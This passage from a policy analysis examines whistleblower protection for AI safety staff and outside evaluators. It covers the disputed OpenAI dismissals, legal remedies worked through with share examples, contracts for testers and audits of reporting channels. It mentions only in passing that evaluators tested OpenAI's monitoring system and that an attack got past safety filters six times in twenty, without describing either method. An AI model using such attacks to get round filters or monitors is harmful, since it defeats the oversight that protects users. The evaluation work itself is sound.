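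Greenblatt works for Redwood Research and was under contract to METR for the Hugging Face investigation, during which he worked on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR and Redwood also spent three weeks that summer testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system. OpenAI's staff therefore had good reasons to talk to him, though perhaps not on Signal or about everything. Neither the dates nor the contents of the chats have been confirmed.

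### What would settle the dispute

The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. OpenAI denies that it wanted to punish people for raising concerns, and Korbak's account of what he was told is about how he communicated with METR. OpenAI could have dismissed him for telling METR too much without caring whether he had raised a concern. Balesni does believe that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests, but he has published no document that proves it.

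OpenAI says its policies were clear, but the researchers' letter says they were still taking shape. OpenAI could do much to settle this by publishing the policies with their dates, but it has not done so. It also has not said what information the researchers mishandled or how it treated other employees who did similar things. The researchers have not published the messages or the material they shared, and their letter doesn't identify a particular warning that they think led to their dismissal.

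The disappearing messages look like concealment, and the researchers can no longer use them to show that the conversations were harmless. But if a court ever required OpenAI to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, the loss of those messages would hurt OpenAI too.

It is unconfirmed whether any of the three has brought a legal claim. The public evidence does not establish that OpenAI retaliated against them, or that they did what OpenAI accuses them of. Koch and his co-authors note that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which included a promise to work with an outside evaluator. The timing is embarrassing for OpenAI, but a company can welcome evaluators and still insist on controlling what its staff tell them.

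The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. That has not happened, as METR was one of the four groups OpenAI named in November. Their other fear, that outside assessors would get narrower access, has more support because Apollo complained about its own pilot.

### Why talking to an evaluator may not be protected

Even if OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for talking to METR, he might have no claim under SB 53, because METR is not on the law's list of recipients. Also, much of what a technical contact tells an evaluator concerns ordinary matters, such as where the logs are and what a spreadsheet column means, and reveals no danger or breach of the law.

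The fact that reporting was part of his job is less of an obstacle. California's general whistleblower law expressly protects reports made as part of an employee's duties, and Murray's complaint to his supervisor was also about the work UBS paid him to do. But the general law doesn't list private evaluators as recipients either.

So a court could accept Korbak's whole account and still rule against him. OpenAI might have a good defence if it said it dismissed him for talking to METR, though that would look bad in the press.

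Balesni may have a slightly better argument, because he says he discussed monitorability with board members and executives, who are the kind of recipients SB 53 covers. He would still have to show that he described a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and that this contributed to his dismissal. Wang's message to the executive was about an email account, so it would not count, though she could rely on any safety concern she raised in her other work.

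One way to close this gap is to expand the list of lawful recipients to include any outside evaluator the developer has brought in. The protection could cover only safety information within the evaluator's assignment. Korbak and colleagues ask for something simpler that OpenAI could do without a new law, which is to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups. The rules should name the approved messaging apps and the person to ask in doubtful cases, and say that a first good-faith mistake leads to a warning.

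### Two other dismissals at OpenAI

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior executive who had opposed the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, and that her departure was unrelated to anything she had raised. She denies discriminating against him.

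The timing would help her in court, but it is not proof. A company has to deal with a discrimination complaint even if the accused person has recently criticised a product. It would help to know whether the complaint came before or after her objections, whether the investigators knew about those objections, and how OpenAI handled similar complaints against other executives. None of this is public, and no tribunal is known to have ruled on the case.

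She might also struggle to show that she made a protected disclosure. An unsuitable product is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so she would probably need to have told OpenAI that she suspected the launch would break a law, such as one that protects children.

The causal link may be the easy part of proving retaliation in the older case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information in a planning document he shared with outside researchers. According to the blog post *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*, Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that a memo he had written about the company's security was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". OpenAI later denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

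If his account is right, it would satisfy even the ordinary test, because he would have kept his job without the memo. He would still have needed a law that protected the memo. In 2024, California law probably didn't protect a warning about weak security with no suspected violation behind it.

### What a successful claimant can recover

Suppose the evaluator in the invented case wins. The remedies depend on the law.

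| | Sarbanes-Oxley | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposal) | British law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job back | Yes | Possibly, by court order | Yes | A tribunal can order it, but the employer can refuse and pay more |
| Lost pay | In full, with interest | No formula in the act | Double, with interest | Compensation without an upper limit |
| Lost shares | Not named, but the law promises to make the employee "whole" | Not named | Not named | Can count as a financial loss |
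| Legal fees | Yes | The court may award them | Yes | Each side normally pays its own |
| Help before the case ends | The Labor Department can order temporary reinstatement | The court can issue a temporary order | Probably as under Sarbanes-Oxley | Pay can continue until the hearing, if the employee applies within seven days |

A whistleblower can win a retaliation case and still lose money unless the award covers legal fees. The trial court awarded Murray about $900,000 for his losses and nearly $1.8 million for his lawyers, before the appeals court set the verdict aside.

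Getting the job back may not help a safety researcher much, because the work depends on access to models and on colleagues who will talk to them. A developer could obey a reinstatement order by providing a desk and a salary while keeping the researcher away from anything important, so the order should specify the access as well as the job title. If the working relationship is beyond repair, American courts can award "front pay", which compensates for lost future earnings.

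### An example with shares

The biggest uncertainty for AI staff is what happens to their unvested shares. Say the evaluator earns $280,000 a year and has a grant of 40,000 shares, a quarter of which vest each year. If the developer dismisses the evaluator after exactly one year, when each share is worth $30, the 30,000 unvested shares are worth $900,000, more than three years' salary.

The case takes two years, during which the evaluator finds no other work and the share price rises to $60. The evaluator has lost $560,000 in salary. Another 20,000 shares, now worth $1.2 million, would have vested in that time, and the last 10,000, worth $600,000, in the year ahead. The total loss is $2.36 million, excluding interest and tax.

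| What the court awards | Amount | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Salary only | $560,000 | 24% |
| Double salary, no shares | $1,120,000 | 47% |
| Salary, and 20,000 shares at the old price of $30 | $1,160,000 | 49% |
| Salary, and 20,000 shares at the new price of $60 | $1,760,000 | 75% |
| The same, plus the job back with the last 10,000 shares restored | $2,360,000 | 100% |
| Double salary, and double the value of 20,000 shares at $60 | $3,520,000 | 149% |

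Senator Grassley's bill would provide double back pay, but it doesn't make clear whether back pay includes equity. If a court counted only salary, the evaluator would recover less than half of the loss. Including the shares that would have vested would raise the award by $2.4 million. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words about equity to the bill.

Courts also normally subtract what the person earned elsewhere. If an evaluator spent the two years teaching for $100,000 a year, a court would subtract $200,000 from the salary loss.

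The parties would also argue over the price of the shares, particularly at a private company whose shares rarely change hands. Awarding the shares themselves would be simpler. The evaluator would then gain or lose from any change in the price, as they would have if they had stayed. A developer could agree in advance to let the shares keep vesting into a separate account while a retaliation claim is pending, and to release them to whoever wins.

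Misconduct discovered after a dismissal can reduce an award. In a 1995 Supreme Court case, a newspaper company had dismissed an employee and only later learned that she had copied confidential documents. The Court held that the copying did not excuse an unlawful dismissal, but that back pay should generally stop on the day the company discovered it and that the company would not usually have to rehire her. If the developer found three months after the dismissal that the evaluator had also sent working prompts to a friend, the salary award could fall from $560,000 to $70,000. An insider who wants to keep evidence should therefore ask a lawyer what to copy before copying it.

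### Help while the case is pending

After a two-year wait, even a large award can't repair some losses, such as when a foreign worker has had to leave the US and the life they had there. Workers on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled staff, normally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change status or leave the country.

Temporary orders are meant to prevent this. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the Labor Department can order a company to take an employee back as soon as it finds reasonable cause to believe the complaint, and the company's objection does not suspend the order. Courts do not always enforce these orders, though. In 2006 a federal appeals court declined to enforce one, and the judges could not agree on the reason. California's temporary orders come directly from a court, so a company would find them harder to ignore.

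A developer with good intentions could offer something similar by contract, keeping a dismissed safety employee on paid leave for perhaps 60 days, until an outside reviewer has read the file. The evaluator's salary for that period would be about $47,000. A company that had really found a serious breach could cut off the employee's access to its systems on the first day and would lose little by paying for the review.

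### When a developer drops a tester

A contracted testing group's losses are harder to measure, because the developer can punish the group by not hiring it again. Suppose the group earns $400,000 for each model it tests and usually tests two a year for this developer. After the group gives a warning, the developer stops hiring it. This breaks no contract, because the developer never promised more work.

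If there was a 70% chance that the developer would otherwise have hired the group for both models, the expected loss in the first year is $560,000. American courts are usually reluctant to award such uncertain profits. For a group that takes no payment, as Transluce takes none from OpenAI, the same calculation gives zero, even though the group has lost access to the models it exists to study.

Legislators and courts can choose to treat the loss of a contract as retaliation. The EU's directive does so, as long as European law covers the tester. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1996 for Keen Umbehr, a rubbish haulier in Kansas who had criticised the county board and then lost his contract with the county. The Court held that the First Amendment protects independent contractors as well as employees from this kind of punishment. But the First Amendment restrains only the government,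 so it doesn't stop a frontier developer from dropping a critic. The ruling also left open whether the protection extends to bidders with no existing contract.

Until a statute covers testers, the remedy has to be in their agreement with the developer. The clause proposed earlier would require the developer to give written reasons if it dropped a tester within twelve months of a report. The agreement could add that if a court finds those reasons false, the developer must pay a fixed sum, such as the tester's average yearly fees, so the tester would not have to prove what it would have earned. An unpaid tester should be able to ask instead for access to the next model, on terms no worse than those of any other outside tester.

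A developer might comply grudgingly with an order for access, and a court could not supervise every request for logs. The group could at least publish what it asked for and what it received, if its agreement allows that.

Individual testers may also need protection from their own employer. A small group that has lost its largest client might dismiss the tester whose report led to the loss, perhaps to win the client back. The tester could have a claim against the group, which may have no money, but probably not against the developer, which has the money to pay.

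## Checking whether a channel works

A retaliation lawsuit can reveal that a company's reporting channel failed, but usually years later and only in one employee's case. A board that wants to know sooner has to check the channel itself.

A board that reads a written policy learns only what the company has promised, and ratings of published policies have the same limit. A low number of reports is no more reassuring, because it may mean that little is wrong, that staff have never heard of the channel, or that they are afraid to use it. The accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that many executive teams had a goal of zero reports. In a 2018 article for NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, they pointed out that a company can easily reach zero by keeping employees unaware of the system or uncomfortable with it.

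Statistics can also make a failure look like a success. Suppose the developer in the invented case closed the file within ten days, after confirming that the right people knew about the evaluator's concern. Its yearly figures would include one more quickly closed report but wouldn't show whether the filters worked.

### Six measures and what they can hide

The benchmarks below are medians, except the figure for changes made, which is a share of all substantiated reports. They come from NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, which covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations in 2025. These organisations are NAVEX customers, so they may take reporting more seriously than most.

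| Measure | Benchmark for 2025 | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff | 1.65 | Whether staff trust the channel more or more is going wrong |
| Share made anonymously | 55% | Whether staff fear giving their names or simply trust the anonymity |
| Share substantiated (the investigator found the report at least partly correct) | 44% | Weak investigations, and reports the company set aside |
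| Time to closure | 28 days | Hard cases still open, or closed on paper only |
| Changes made | No action after 13.7% of substantiated reports | Changes that leave the danger in place |
| What happened to reporters a year later | None | People who kept their jobs but lost influence |

The substantiation rate is easy to misread because NAVEX leaves out cases with too little information to decide. If a company receives 40 reports, confirms 10, rejects 15 and closes 15 for lack of information, its rate is 40%, though it confirmed only 25% of the reports it received. Anonymous reports are more likely to be closed for lack of information, since the investigator may have questions and the reporter may not return to answer them. At the typical organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system after filing. Companies confirmed about a third of anonymous reports and half of named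 ones.

"Substantiated" is also an awkward label for a safety concern. Nobody disputes that the evaluator's attack succeeded six times in twenty, but it is still unclear whether the filters would stop it. A developer should record whether anyone tested the filters against the attack, and what the result was.

Closure times can also mislead because, NAVEX warns, some companies mark a case closed on the day they pass it to another department, which may still be investigating it. For safety concerns, a more useful figure is the share that the company decided before the release in question. The board should also look at how long people wait after an incident before reporting it. The median is eight days, which would leave two days in the invented case.

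What happened to people after they reported is the hardest of these to measure and probably the most important. The board should compare their pay, promotions, share grants and access to models with those of similar colleagues who did not report. Suppose 12 people gave their names when they reported, and four have left within a year. If 15% of similar staff leave each year, the board would expect about two departures, and there is a 9% chance that four or more would leave by luck. That is a good reason to interview all four, but it does not prove retaliation.

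Complaints of retaliation are a poor substitute for this comparison. Companies in the benchmark upheld 16% of them, far below the rate for reports in general. Many of the complaints may have been unfounded, but the companies were also investigating their own conduct.

### Surveys of AI workers

Anonymous surveys can reach people who never used the channel. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported on a survey that Movchan Agency published on its own blog. In it, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about safety concerns in internal meetings, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

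The headline overstates the result. Respondents said they had stayed silent about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. That would include someone who once let an exaggerated accuracy figure pass, and presumably someone who kept quiet in a meeting but wrote to the manager afterwards. The exact wording of the question is unconfirmed, as are the number of respondents, how the agency found them and whether any work at a frontier developer. Recruitment matters most, because the 82% would be accurate to within about eight points with only 100 respondents chosen at random, while a much larger group of volunteers could be badly unrepresentative.

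The survey is therefore some evidence that silence is common among people who work on AI, but its 82% figure is not a reliable estimate for safety staff. The survey also does not measure whether respondents knew about or trusted a formal channel.

A survey of people who use AI at work produced a much lower figure. According to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, three in ten told Writer, a company that sells AI software, that they did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour internally. Both results can be true, because a person can feel safe in general and still remember one meeting where they kept quiet.

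AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It covers reporting channels, barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. No results seem to be public yet. For now, the best evidence on whether frontier staff know and trust their channels is AIWI's earlier interviews, in which many staff did not know about or understand their company's system.

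A board could not use the survey's results to judge its own channel, because respondents need not name their employer and AIWI will not compare companies. To keep out impostors, AIWI includes questions that only an insider could answer. It also promises to collect no metadata, yet says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey. Cautious engineers who notice this contradiction might not take part.

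A company that runs its own survey should ask about particular events, because general ratings can hide concerns. Levin (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, studied a consulting firm where employees filled in a short survey and then discussed the same subjects with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, an employee rated a subject favourably and later voiced a substantive concern about it. "Do you feel able to speak up?" is therefore a weaker question than "In the past year, did you have a serious safety concern that your manager did not resolve, and whom did you tell?"

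### What Stubben and Welch found

Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) is the source of the earlier finding that companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and fewer and smaller fines. According to NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, the study used nearly two million reports from NAVEX's system, dating from 2004 to 2017. The data on government fines came from the Corporate Research Project of Good Jobs First.

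Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of internal whistleblowing systems was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1% less paid in settlements. A system counted as more active if it received more reports and the reports contained more information. For a company with 50 pending lawsuits, a 3.8% reduction is about two lawsuits. The association was stronger over three years.

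The lawsuits were counted a year after the reports, so they are less likely to have driven the reporting. Good management could still explain both the reporting and the lawsuits. The companies with active systems were also older and more profitable, which could affect lawsuits too. An experiment would be more convincing. A company could promote its channel in a randomly chosen half of its offices and compare the results with those in the other half.

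*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) correctly says that more reports do not necessarily mean more problems. It goes further than its data when it adds that more reports indicate an effort by management to get ahead of problems. That is sometimes true, but a company with more harassment will probably receive more reports of harassment too.

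The study is weak evidence that a heavily used channel prevents dangerous releases at a frontier developer, because lawsuits and fines mostly follow harm that has already happened.

### A developer with 3,000 staff

At the median rate of 1.65 reports per 100 staff, a developer with 3,000 employees would receive about 50 reports a year. However, the median depends heavily on which organisations it includes. Large organisations receive fewer reports per head than small ones, and companies that log only their hotline and web form count fewer than those that also log emails and conversations. In data for 2024, NAVEX (2025) also found a lower rate in Europe.

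| Comparison group | Reports per 100 staff | Expected for 3,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations, median | 1.65 | 50 |
| All organisations, middle half | 0.71 to 4.36 | 21 to 131 |
| Organisations with 2,500 or more staff | About 0.9 to 1.25 | 27 to 38 |
| Only hotline and web reports logged | 1.06 | 32 |
| Every kind of report logged | 2.36 | 71 |
| Based in Europe (2024) | 0.67 | 20 |

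Suppose the developer is American, logs only its hotline and web form, and received six reports last year. It could fairly expect about 30, and the shortfall is too large to be chance. The true gap between this developer and an ordinary company may be somewhat smaller, because the NAVEX benchmark leaves out organisations with fewer than ten reports, as this one would be. Retailers and hospitals also supply much of the data, and their staff may report more often than engineers do.

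The board should first check whether the count includes complaints made outside the channel. If human resources received another 25 by email, staff are raising concerns but not using the channel. Next, the board should ask a random sample of staff where they would take a concern about an executive. If most cannot answer, the company needs to publicise the channel. If they know about it and still avoid it, the more likely explanations are fear and a belief that nothing would happen.

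A normal total would also be weak evidence that the channel works, because a developer could match the benchmark and never receive a warning about a model. Nearly half of reports concern workplace conduct, such as bullying and discrimination. Product quality and safety, the closest category to a dangerous model, makes up 0.69% of reports, or about one every three years for a developer that receives 50 a year.

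The board therefore needs its own estimate of how many safety reports to expect, which would be more informative than any comparison with retailers. Suppose 400 of the 3,000 staff do safety work, 300 of them answer an anonymous survey, and 30 of those had a serious concern in the past year that their manager did not resolve. Two of the 30 used the channel. People with concerns may have been more likely to answer, but even if none of the 100 who didn't answer had one, 28 people had an unresolved concern they did not report through the channel.

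### An audit with planted reports

The compliance team runs the channel, so someone else should audit it, such as an outside firm that reports directly to a board committee. Finance offers a precedent for treating a bad channel as a serious failure. Since 2008, 244 SEC-registered companies have disclosed a missing or inadequate whistleblower policy or hotline as a material weakness in their controls, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*.

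The auditor begins by planting reports. A useful one describes a real flaw that the developer fixed some time ago, with new dates and altered details, so that a technical expert has something to assess. It should not accuse a real person. Two committee members know about the test and can stop it if it is about to delay a release or divert people from an emergency. The auditor files the report through the anonymous line and records:

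- how long the company takes to acknowledge it and to find an expert;
- whether the expert receives the original logs or only a summary;
- whether anyone tries to work out who sent it;
- whether it reaches the board committee, if the policy says it should;
- whether the final answer addresses the danger.

A few successful tests are weak evidence that a channel works. If the channel mishandles one report in four, four planted reports have a 68% chance of exposing the problem, and ten have a 94% chance. If it mishandles one in ten, four planted reports will miss the problem about two times in three. The auditor should therefore spread tests over several years and vary the subject and the apparent seniority of the person accused, using invented roles where necessary.

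Planted reports may also lead investigators to dismiss a strange but genuine warning as a test. The company should require investigators to treat every report as real, and the auditor should reveal each test soon after it ends. The company must also exclude tests from its yearly count of reports.

This method can show how the company handles a report, but not whether a frightened employee would send one. To learn that, the auditor needs to interview past reporters, including those who have left the company. The auditor can invite anonymous reporters through the two-way inbox without learning their names. Useful questions include whether the reporter understood the company's answer, whether their work changed afterwards, and whether they would report again. The auditor should also interview people who raised a concern only with a manager. The company has to release all interviewees in writing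 from any confidentiality term that would prevent a frank answer, and it should never see the interview notes.

### Publishing results when few people report

The developer should then publish a yearly summary giving the number of safety concerns, how many the company decided before the release in question, the median and longest times to a decision, how many reached the board, and how many led to a change or a delay. It would also include the number of retaliation complaints, their outcomes, and the results of the planted reports. AIWI asks for this kind of evidence at its Level 2.

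Such a summary can expose the people who made reports when the numbers are small. If a developer has eight evaluators and publishes "one report about pre-release testing, received in May, confirmed", colleagues may easily guess who sent it. Writing "fewer than five" helps only if readers can't work out the exact number by subtraction. If the total is 30 and the other categories add up to 29, the category marked "fewer than five" contains one report.

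The developer can combine categories, leave out months and publish three-year totals. Three safety reports a year would then appear as nine, making it harder to link any of them to a person. But a channel could stop working in the third year without visibly changing the total. The board committee and the auditor should therefore see the yearly figures, and the auditor should state publicly whether the latest year differed sharply from the earlier ones.

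The committee should receive only the names and details it needs, because a member may know the people involved. To compare reporters with their colleagues, the auditor can match the reporting and personnel records separately and give the committee only the result. If there are only two or three reporters, even that result could identify someone, so the auditor should ask them before sharing it.
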